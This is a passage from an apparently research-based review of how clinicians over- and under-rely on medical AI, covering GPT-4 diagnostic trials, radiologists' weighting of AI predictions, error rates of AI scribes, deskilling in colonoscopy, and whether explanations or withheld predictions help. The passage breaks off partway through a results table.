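Clinicians also make poor use of tools that are more accurate than they are, which a low positive predictive value can't explain. The best-known example is a late-2023 trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

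Physicians' median score was 76 percent with the language model and 74 percent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). The model working alone scored 16 points above the group with conventional resources (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 30). Physicians therefore gained little from access to a model that did much better than they did.

The trial doesn't show that the physicians saw good answers and rejected them. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave the model when it worked alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and more than half of the 50 had used such models less than once a month, so some may never have seen the answer that would have helped. The model's score also came from only three runs through the six cases.

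Later experiments have been more encouraging but are hard to compare with this one. The assistant that improved the Spanish family physicians' diagnoses in simulated consultations showed its suggestions unprompted, so the physicians didn't have to know what to ask. Even so, in 16 of the 89 consultations where the displayed suggestion was right, the physician's first diagnosis was different. The Pakistani trial used the newer GPT-4o, but every participant had AI recommendations, so it can't show how much the model improved on their own reasoning.

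### How radiologists weigh AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured how much weight clinicians give to AI more directly in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy by how close the estimates were to the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

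The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18 percent closer to them, but on average became no more accurate. Statistically combining their readings with the AI's would have produced an AUROC of 0.88, so the predictions could have improved their accuracy. The radiologists had seen 50 example cases with the AI's output beforehand, and only 16 percent said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate.

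To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist revises her estimate. They expressed her opinion as odds, so that a 20 percent chance of disease is odds of 1 to 4. An ideal reader would multiply her own odds by the strength of the AI's new evidence. On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition:

revised log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (her own log-odds)

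An ideal reader would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and her own estimate (d = 1). The best-fitting model gave a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 percent and the AI's evidence is strong enough to multiply her odds by 16. Her estimate should rise to 80 percent, but with these weights it rises to only about 38 percent. Other versions of the model put b as high as 0.53, still far below the ideal.

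*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same underweighting in a separate experiment. Participants seemed to give the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate.

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, and a radiologist sees a shadow that makes her think the chance is 60 percent. The AI gives 30 percent. Since that is well above 10 percent, she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate. But this counts the shadow twice, because the AI examined it too. If the AI normally gives a much higher figure for shadows like this one, its 30 percent should have lowered her estimate.

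Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how this double counting would affect a radiologist's estimate, then examined how her error changed when she saw the AI's output. They measured error as the distance between her stated probability and the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Expected effect of double counting | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| She moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
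| She moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| She moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The improvement in the first row almost exactly cancels the harm in the other two, so the radiologists did no better on average even though they took a good tool's output into account.

### Differences between radiologists

In the same experiment, 48 percent of the radiologists were more accurate with AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyses the experiment's data on 140 radiologists and 15 diagnostic tasks. On a 100-point scale of error, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with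 AI tools didn't reliably predict who would benefit.

Skill also did not predict how much radiologists gained from AI, although a simpler analysis would have suggested that weaker radiologists gained the most. A radiologist who does badly on some cases through bad luck will tend to do better on them next time, with or without AI. Yu and colleagues accounted for this by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, and the overall relationship was then no longer statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin that found a more promising predictor, which is that radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from AI.

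Radiologists also differ widely in how often they accept AI flags in ordinary practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American health system who read 117,063 scans for suspected clots in the lung. Software flagged some scans and moved them up the worklist. Radiologists agreed with 97 percent of its negative results but only 84 percent of its flags. Some rejected about half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all.

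Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the program's flags for clots in the first year and 12 percent in the second. They may have learned that the program was better than they thought, or they may have become less careful. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations, because the study measured how often radiologists agreed with the program, not whether the flags were correct. They cite an average sensitivity of 88 percent and specificity of 86 percent for programs of this type. If this program were typical and 15 percent of patients had a clot, nearly half of its flags would be false, and even rejecting 30 percent would be too few. If it were much more accurate, 30 percent could have been far too many.

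The researchers also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to look at it. Radiologists who did this for about 8 percent of alerts agreed with 81 percent of the flags, as did those who did it for about 45 percent. Those in between, at 26 percent, agreed with 91 percent. The group that looked least often seems to have bypassed the tool and the group that looked most often seems to have checked it closely, but they would have the same override rate.

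### Why clinicians discount AI

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015, in experiments on people who were not clinicians. A clinician will usually see a mistake early. If a tool is right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, she has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one error in the first 20 outputs, but she can infer very little about the tool's accuracy from that. Strong and colleagues cite healthcare studies in which trust fell sharply after visible errors even though the tool was performing as well as expected.

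There is some evidence of this aversion in healthcare, but it concerns trust more than reliance. It also doesn't fit the lung-clot study very well, because radiologists there came to reject fewer flags even though they must have seen plenty of errors over the years.

Double counting has the best evidence, because Agarwal and colleagues tested it in practising radiologists and it explained the results better than the alternatives. But it explains why the radiologists did badly with the AI information they used, not why they used so little of it, so it is not really a cause of under-reliance.

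Another explanation is that clinicians discount AI to protect their standing, because it threatens their sense of professional judgement. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence from clinicians. If it were the main cause, one might expect senior radiologists to resist the most, since they have the most standing to lose, but in the lung-clot study, experience had no clear relationship with agreement. The experienced pathologists described earlier did depend less on the software, but they may have had good reason to be confident.

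Fear of being blamed or sued for a missed diagnosis could make doctors reluctant to rule out a disease based on an algorithm's output. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of this idea, in which radiologists raise their estimates of the probability of disease in response to AI but never lower them. They found that radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI rated a disease as very unlikely. But the cases came from past patients, so nobody could be sued, and fear of blame may well have more influence in a hospital.

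### What under-reliance costs

The harm from rejecting a correct output depends on what the output was. If a radiologist rejects a correct flag for a clot in the lung and nobody else finds it, the patient goes without treatment. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite death rates of over 30 percent without treatment and under 10 percent with it. The difference probably overstates the danger of a rejected flag, since the clots that radiologists dispute are likely to be smaller. If the radiologist rejects a correct negative result, the patient may get unnecessary treatment. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues seemed to consider a missed finding about twice as bad as a false alarm, judging by when they recommended follow-up.

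Evidence of harm is limited. Wong and colleagues report a link between overridden medication warnings and prescribing errors or harm to patients, but this doesn't prove that the overrides were the cause. In the lung-clot study, death rates were roughly unchanged after the software was introduced, but that comparison covers all patients, so it doesn't show what happened to the few whose correct flags radiologists rejected.

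Reducing under-reliance can easily increase over-reliance. If a hospital raised the threshold for an alert, more of its alerts would be correct and staff would have better reason to act on them. But the alerts would miss more patients, and staff who had learned to trust them might be more reassured when none appeared. Hospitals could also suppress the alerts that clinicians usually override. Lee and colleagues trained a program that predicted overrides with 91 to 96 percent accuracy, but where clinicians override 90 percent of alerts, always predicting an override would be 90 percent accurate. A program trained on overrides also learns the clinicians' mistakes, so if they habitually dismiss a useful warning, it will hide that warning from them.

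Encouraging clinicians to give AI more weight has a similar drawback, because they would follow more of its errors. If they kept double counting, they would also move further in the wrong direction in readings like those in the last row of the table.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. They worked out the best division for one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung. Even when they assumed that a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, the best division gave radiologists only 51 percent of the cases, mostly without AI. The AI would read the other 49 percent with no radiologist to catch its mistakes.

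## What happens when accepting is easier than checking?

Built-in AI removes most of the time, clicks and thought needed to accept a draft, but does little to make checking one easier. A physician can sign a drafted note with one click, while checking it still requires her to remember what the patient said or reopen the chart.

### How checking fades

Behaviour changes gradually. For example, a physician is in her first week with a scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The draft is already there when she opens the note, and it stays unless she changes it. She reads her first 20 drafts line by line and finds some clumsy phrases but nothing that matters. Those checks took time and seem to have achieved nothing, and patients are waiting, so she reads the next 20 faster. By the second month she may be glancing at the plan and signing.

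A clinician who misses a serious error in an AI-written draft probably won't hear about it. Another doctor may see the harm months later and have no reason to trace it to the draft. The clinician therefore sees most of the software's successes and few of its failures, so ordinary learning from experience can lead her to trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

Reading an AI scribe's note more carefully would only partly help a clinician catch its errors, because omissions don't appear on the screen. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, points out that the clinician has to recall the missing detail, possibly after seeing several more patients.

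### The price of a full check

Suppose one draft in 100 contains a serious error, and a full check takes 90 seconds and always finds it. A physician has to fully check 100 drafts, on average, to catch one error, which takes 150 minutes. If she handles 40 drafts a day, counting notes, messages and summaries, full checks take an hour. If she spends 15 seconds on each draft instead, she finishes in ten minutes.

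At forty drafts a day, there are two serious errors in a five-day week, on average. The table is based on the assumptions that a skim catches half of the errors and that the riskiest quarter of drafts contains three-quarters of them.

| How she checks 40 drafts a day | Time per day | Serious errors caught per week |
|---|---|---|
| Full check of every draft | 60 minutes | 2 of 2 |
| 15-second skim of every draft | 10 minutes | 1 of 2 |
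| Full check of the riskiest 10, skim of the other 30 | 22.5 minutes | 1.75 of 2 |

Moving from skimming to full checks takes the doctor another 250 minutes a week and catches one more error. That is easily worthwhile if the error is a tenfold overdose, but hard to justify if it is the wrong date for an old operation.

Skimming is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, would be obvious at a glance or would be caught before anyone acted on it. A note for a routine blood pressure visit, read five minutes afterwards, often meets that standard. It is unsafe to skim doses, allergies, new diagnoses or the follow-up of abnormal results, where a single wrong or missing line could change treatment and nobody else will look at it first. The same applies to advice sent directly to a patient, for example that his chest pain can wait until Monday.

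The seemingly sensible compromise in the third row of the table requires her to know which drafts are risky before she has read them properly. The type of draft gives some indication, since a reply about a drug is riskier than one about parking, but it is less useful for catching omissions. For example, a draft about a sore knee looks harmless because the software left out the patient's weight loss.

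### What scribes get wrong

More than one in 100 real drafts may contain serious errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors.

| Type of error | Share of rated drafts | Example |
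|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | The patient's weight loss and fatigue were missing |
| Invented information | 11.5% | The plan included aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | A spouse's anxiety medication appeared as the patient's |
| Bias | 1.1% | – |

The physicians judged that 19 drafts (5.3 percent) contained an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. At that rate, 90-second checks would take about 28 minutes for each serious error caught, which makes the case for checking much stronger than in the imaginary clinic.

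The true rate of omissions could be higher than 18 percent. Half of the ratings came at least 3.9 hours after the visit, and a physician can't report a missing detail she has forgotten. The participants were also volunteers, who may be more forgiving of a tool they wanted to try.

Biro avoided the problem of memory by having researchers and medical residents act out 11 scripts, adapted from recordings of real visits, in front of two commercial scribes. The residents then checked the 44 drafts and found errors in 31 of them (70 percent). Of the 127 errors, 88 were omissions. The two products made about the same number of errors, but the mix differed. Omissions were 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's, and a quarter of the second product's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text. A doctor who had learned what to look for in one product would need to learn again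 if her hospital changed vendors.

Tests of other products also found errors, though their rates are hard to compare.

- *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* examined six scribes for primary care and found omissions in the output of all six.
- A 2025 study led by Anderson found an average of 3.0 errors per case with the potential for moderate to severe harm across five scribes, according to The Hospitalist.
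- Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests in which 20 approved vendors' scribes processed two simulated visits, as Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports. All 20 made at least one error. These included wrong medications and missing mental health details, according to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, which adds that physicians pushed back on the report.

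None of the 20 vendors is free of errors, but two visits per vendor are far too few to estimate any vendor's error rate.

Doctors also forget things, so the errors in AI notes are easier to judge alongside human notes. In one study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians documented the same five primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes on a 50-point scale without knowing who had written them. The AI notes scored lower, by as much as 23 points in one case, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) lists thoroughness, organisation and usefulness as particular weaknesses. That is a poor result for the software, but hospitals use it to produce drafts for clinicians to finish, so a fairer comparison would be between notes clinicians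 write themselves and drafts they correct in the time they have.

Some errors are easy to catch because they are absurd. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that an AI scribe used in Dutch turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the word for plant care. They also caught "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a note about a patient who had only described his cancer history. The second error is more dangerous because a doctor might expect to see such a sentence in a medical note.

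### How much clinicians edit

At UC Davis, the vendor could supply editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words, though individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. They left 143 notes (14.9 percent) exactly as the software had drafted them.

A physician may read a note and leave it unedited because it needs no changes. Physicians had no complaint about 68 percent of the drafts they rated, so this may be true of many of the 143 unedited notes. Editing a note also doesn't show that the physician checked its facts. Physicians edited about 85 percent of notes but found errors in only 32 percent of those they rated, so much of the editing was probably stylistic. The share of words changed therefore has the same weakness as an override rate, since a doctor could rewrite half a note and leave a wrong dose in the other half.

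The unedited notes still deserve attention. If physicians were equally likely to leave a note unedited whether or not it contained a serious error, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have entered the record unedited with a serious error (7,545 × 0.149 × 0.053). The real number is presumably lower, since a physician who notices an error will usually fix it. But some edited notes must have kept their errors too, and the pilot didn't count those.

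### What scribes save

Clinicians have good reasons to want scribes despite these errors. The 2025 and 2026 trials found modest time savings and more consistent signs of relief.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. For two months, one group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use Nabla, and the third worked as usual. Nabla reduced the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5 percent compared with usual care. DAX made no clear difference (1.7 percent less, with a confidence interval from 9.4 percent less to 5.9 percent more). Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the effect per drafted note may have been larger. On a 400-point scale of task load, scores fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla compared with usual care, though the interval for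 Nabla just included zero. Users of both products said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

In a second randomised trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, 66 clinicians got access to a scribe in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week study, and those still waiting served as the comparison group (Rethinking Clinical Trials). Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* appears to summarise the same trial. Clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours per day (about 22 minutes) on documentation and reported less exhaustion, but their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly.

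In the largest study, which was not randomised, Rotenstein and colleagues compared changes among 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record overall. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* adds that the 32 percent of users who used scribes in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time. The time clinicians spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly.

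Burnout figures look more dramatic but come from weaker study designs. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just received a tool they hoped for may feel better for a month even if the tool doesn't help. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on burnout as limited, and its estimates are consistent with a future study finding no effect.

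AI scribes save so little time that extra checking could use it all up. If a clinician sees 16 patients in eight hours, saving 16 minutes means saving one minute per visit. One more minute spent checking each note would cancel that, or two more minutes if she uses the scribe for half of her visits. The time clinicians already spent checking has been subtracted from these savings, but it may not have been much. If a hospital fills the saved minutes with another patient, they are no longer available for checking. Extra checking is less likely to cancel the relief clinicians report, because some of that relief seems to come from looking at the patient instead of the keyboard.

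### Drafted replies to patients

Clinicians have been selective about using AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, even though short replies and long inboxes should make this the clearest case of accepting being easier than checking. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

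Results from single institutions are similar. *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication*, from UC San Diego, reports that drafts spared physicians some mental effort but did not make them answer faster at UC San Diego Health, one of the first systems to try the tool. Dartmouth researchers used 146,000 real conversations with more than 10,000 patients to compare AI drafts with what physicians would write. The drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*.

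These findings suggest that physicians read mediocre drafts closely because they have to edit them. A physician who has to cut three paragraphs down to one has to read all three. As drafts improve, she will have less to fix and may stop reading them closely. The low use and heavy editing in the early pilots are therefore weak evidence that physicians will read later drafts as closely.

A pleasant style could make clinicians quicker to accept AI drafts without checking them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a small study by Kaur and colleagues in which clinicians rated ten AI replies as more empathetic and readable than ten by real doctors, but not significantly more accurate or relevant. A physician who takes warmth and clear prose as signs of a careful answer could therefore overestimate a draft's accuracy.

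None of these pilots can show how often physicians send drafts containing factual errors, because nobody had established which drafts were wrong. Measuring that requires planting errors in the drafts, as Biro and colleagues did with primary care physicians in a separate simulation in 2025.

### How an omission becomes history

Unlike an error in a message, which reaches one patient once, an error in a note stays in the record for other people and software to use. For example, a 61-year-old man might see his doctor about a sore knee and mention on the way out that he has lost weight without trying. The AI scribe might draft a good note about the knee but leave out the weight loss.

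1. The doctor reviews the draft that evening, after 15 more patients. Everything in it is correct, so she signs it. The note is now the official account of the visit.
2. Two months later the man sees a second doctor about tiredness. Software summarises his chart for her as "knee osteoarthritis, otherwise well". It has turned the absence of a complaint into a statement about his health.
3. She asks about his sleep and his mood. The summary gives her no reason to ask about weight, and he assumes that his doctors already know. Her own note, which the scribe drafts partly from the chart, repeats "otherwise well".
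4. A specialist now finds the same phrase in a summary and a signed note, and nothing to contradict it in the first note. They look like independent confirmations, but all of them depend on one draft.

Checking the sources doesn't reveal the error. If the second doctor follows the summary's link to the first note, she will find no mention of weight loss, as the summary implied. The only accurate record was the recording of the conversation, if the hospital kept it.

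Copying makes this worse than ordinary forgetfulness. If three doctors each took the man's history from scratch and each had a 10 percent chance of missing the weight loss, all three would miss it one time in 1,000. If the second and third relied on the first doctor's note, all three would miss it one time in ten.

Doctors copied one another's notes long before language models existed, and a patient who keeps losing weight will eventually mention it again. There also seems to be little direct evidence of how often an omission travels this far. Researchers could measure this by planting errors and tracking them. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* uses that method for an earlier step. It includes 20 deliberate interpreter errors in scripted Spanish and English visits and checks which ones two AI scribes carry into the note. Researchers could extend the same scripts to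 include a summary and a second visit.

### Colonoscopy without the software

Clinicians who check less may also become worse at working unaided. The study most often cited for this is about colonoscopy, where the software draws a box around each possible growth. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared how 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without the software before and after their centres began using it routinely. Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4 percent) in the three months before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) in the three months after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

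Other explanations are harder to dismiss because patients were not assigned at random. Sánchez lists changes over time, season and the mix of patients as possible causes. The last seems the most worrying. If doctors tended to switch the software on for people they thought likely to have adenomas, the people left for unassisted procedures would have had fewer adenomas.

Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They may have got used to waiting for the software's box and searched less actively without it, in which case they could search properly again if they made the effort. Three months is long enough to form a habit, but a short time for an experienced specialist to forget how to recognise an adenoma. A study by Troya and colleagues offers some support for this explanation, as endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they used the software.

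*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested how endoscopists perform after AI software is removed. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures in three phases and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before the software | While using it | After its removal |
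|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced group's apparent gain disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which endoscopist did each procedure, so there was no clear sign of lasting learning. The three inexperienced endoscopists who had found polyps least often at the start did few procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

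The two studies can both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software for other patients when their unassisted results fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once the software is removed. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software much, since it didn't help them find more polyps. Among the inexperienced Norwegians, more than a year of additional practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Together, the results make a lasting loss seem doubtful, but they are still a reason to worry about the software failing in a clinic that normally uses it, because that is closer to the Polish situation.

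### Adding friction on purpose

If the problem is that accepting AI output is too easy, a hospital can add steps before a clinician can accept it. UC San Diego Health's pilot had physicians edit and approve each AI-drafted reply before sending it, according to UC San Diego's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot*. The patient also sees a notice that reads "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* reports that members of the AI governance committee debated whether they needed the notice, partly because it might worry patients.

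According to the notice, the physician has edited the message, which wouldn't be true if she sent the draft with a single click. Leaving out the "send now" button, so that the draft always opens in an editing window first, makes the statement more likely to be true, because correcting a sentence there takes hardly more effort than leaving it alone.

Five more seconds on each of 40 drafts adds only about three minutes a day. Without the button, she has to open each draft, but she can still press send without reading it, and after a few weeks the second click may be as automatic as the first. Hospital staff already close pop-up alerts within about five seconds, and they would probably do the same with a confirmation box that appeared on every draft.

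Stronger friction, such as software that made her wait 90 seconds before signing each draft, would take the same hour a day as full checks, and she still might not check anything. She might also stop using the drafts and go back to typing. That would remove the software's errors but bring back her own, along with the exhaustion that the scribe had relieved.

It makes more sense to slow her down only where an error could do serious harm. The software could prompt her to confirm each dose, each change of medication and any advice to wait before seeking care, and let the rest through. Confirmations wouldn't catch omissions, because the software can't highlight a line that isn't there. To catch those, it could prompt her to enter the patient's main concerns before it shows the draft. This is a version of deciding first, which researchers have tested in other settings. For the man with the sore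 knee, two or three words would have been enough to keep his weight loss from being missed. But she would have to type the concerns after every visit, including the many in which the draft had left nothing out.

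## Which changes to display, workflow or training help?

A hospital can try to improve how its clinicians rely on a tool by changing what they see, when they see it or what they know about the tool. The software can explain its output, show a confidence level, or withhold output that is probably wrong. Clinicians can make their own decision before looking at the output, and they can practise on cases where the tool made mistakes.

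Many of these remedies work by making clinicians more sceptical, so they usually reject more correct output too. This can still improve their decisions overall if the tool is weak, but it can cause more mistakes than it prevents if the tool is accurate, as the comparison of Clinicians A and B showed.

A change that helps clinicians tell right output from wrong can avoid this trade-off. To test this, a study must report results separately for cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong, but several of the studies below report only an average.

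### Explaining the output

Clinicians who can see why a tool reached its answer may notice when the reasons are bad. According to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to let clinicians review the logic behind a tool's output.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this idea using models they had deliberately biased. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Each clinician was meant to judge two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with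 a biased model's predictions. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
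|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points (before rounding), with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave much of the harm in place.

The heatmaps should have revealed the error, because they highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But catching it was hard, because a clinician thinking about the patient's lungs had to notice that the colour lay over bone, remember that bone can't show pneumonia, and work out that the model was probably responding to age.

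Heatmaps are even less useful when the model identifies the right area but misclassifies it. If it mistakes fluid from heart failure for pneumonia, the heatmap will highlight the same cloudy patch as it would for real pneumonia. An explanation helps clinicians find an error only if it includes something they can check that would look different if the output were wrong. For example, if a sepsis alert lists the blood result it was based on, they can open the record and see whether that result is out of date. A highlighted patch of lung often gives them nothing like this to check, so it mostly reassures them that the software analyzed that area.

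Other experiments with heatmaps fit this account. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Yet in another study from the review, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for both understandability and trust. A hospital that chose explanations based on what its staff liked could easily choose ones that don't help.

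A study can also easily make explanations look better than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so anything that made them agree with the AI would have raised their accuracy. NYU Langone's evidence has a similar gap. Paul Testa told TechTarget that clinicians there dismissed an alert less often once its first screen showed how much weight each input had carried. They may have stopped rejecting good alerts, or the numbers may have led them to accept bad ones.

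Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which gives a clinician more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or more scans, and to type the diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

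| Format | Model's first answer was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation that came with the answer was itself correct.

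Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The reasoning clearly worked better than the list, but the comparison with the single answer only weakly supports that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with the reasoning as with the single answer, which came with almost no explanation. They did better on the cases where the model was right, and the model was also right on one more case in 20 when it had to write out its steps.

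The step-by-step format still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's answers and explanations were correct. But it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. The radiologists also followed right answers slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0 percent) than when it was right (90.8 percent), the opposite of what one would expect if they had been checking the steps closely.

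The list of five possible diagnoses did badly, which should worry designers because doctors are taught to think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list seems complete, so radiologists choose from it and stop looking for other diagnoses. They add that a list may suit a more accurate model. Their explanation is plausible, but the model's first choice was wrong on more cases in this format, and some of those may have been cases where anyone would be likely to make the same mistake. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so designers could not have discovered the problem with the list by asking them.

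These experiments give little reason to expect that an explanation will, by itself, help readers notice errors. Reasoning that readers are equipped to check seems more promising than a heatmap, but readers who can't check it may follow it when it is wrong, as students did with misleading explanations in the study summarised by EndoAI.

### Withholding doubtful output

To keep clinicians from following wrong predictions, software could hide the predictions most likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to the clinician. Researchers call this selective prediction or deferral, and they have mostly tested it by simulation. They collect decisions from people and from an AI separately, then combine them, assuming that a person who gets no prediction will decide exactly as she would have without any AI.

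*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) reports a second Michigan trial, which tested that assumption. In this trial, 259 clinicians in nine US states again judged patients with respiratory failure. For each patient, they decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could need any combination of the three, or none.

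Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions. For the other 134, the software hid doubtful predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The software could hide the prediction for one condition and still show those for the other two. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that a hidden prediction could be either positive or negative and that they should make their own assessment.

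The results below cover only the conditions for which the software would have hidden its prediction. The model had got nearly all of these wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
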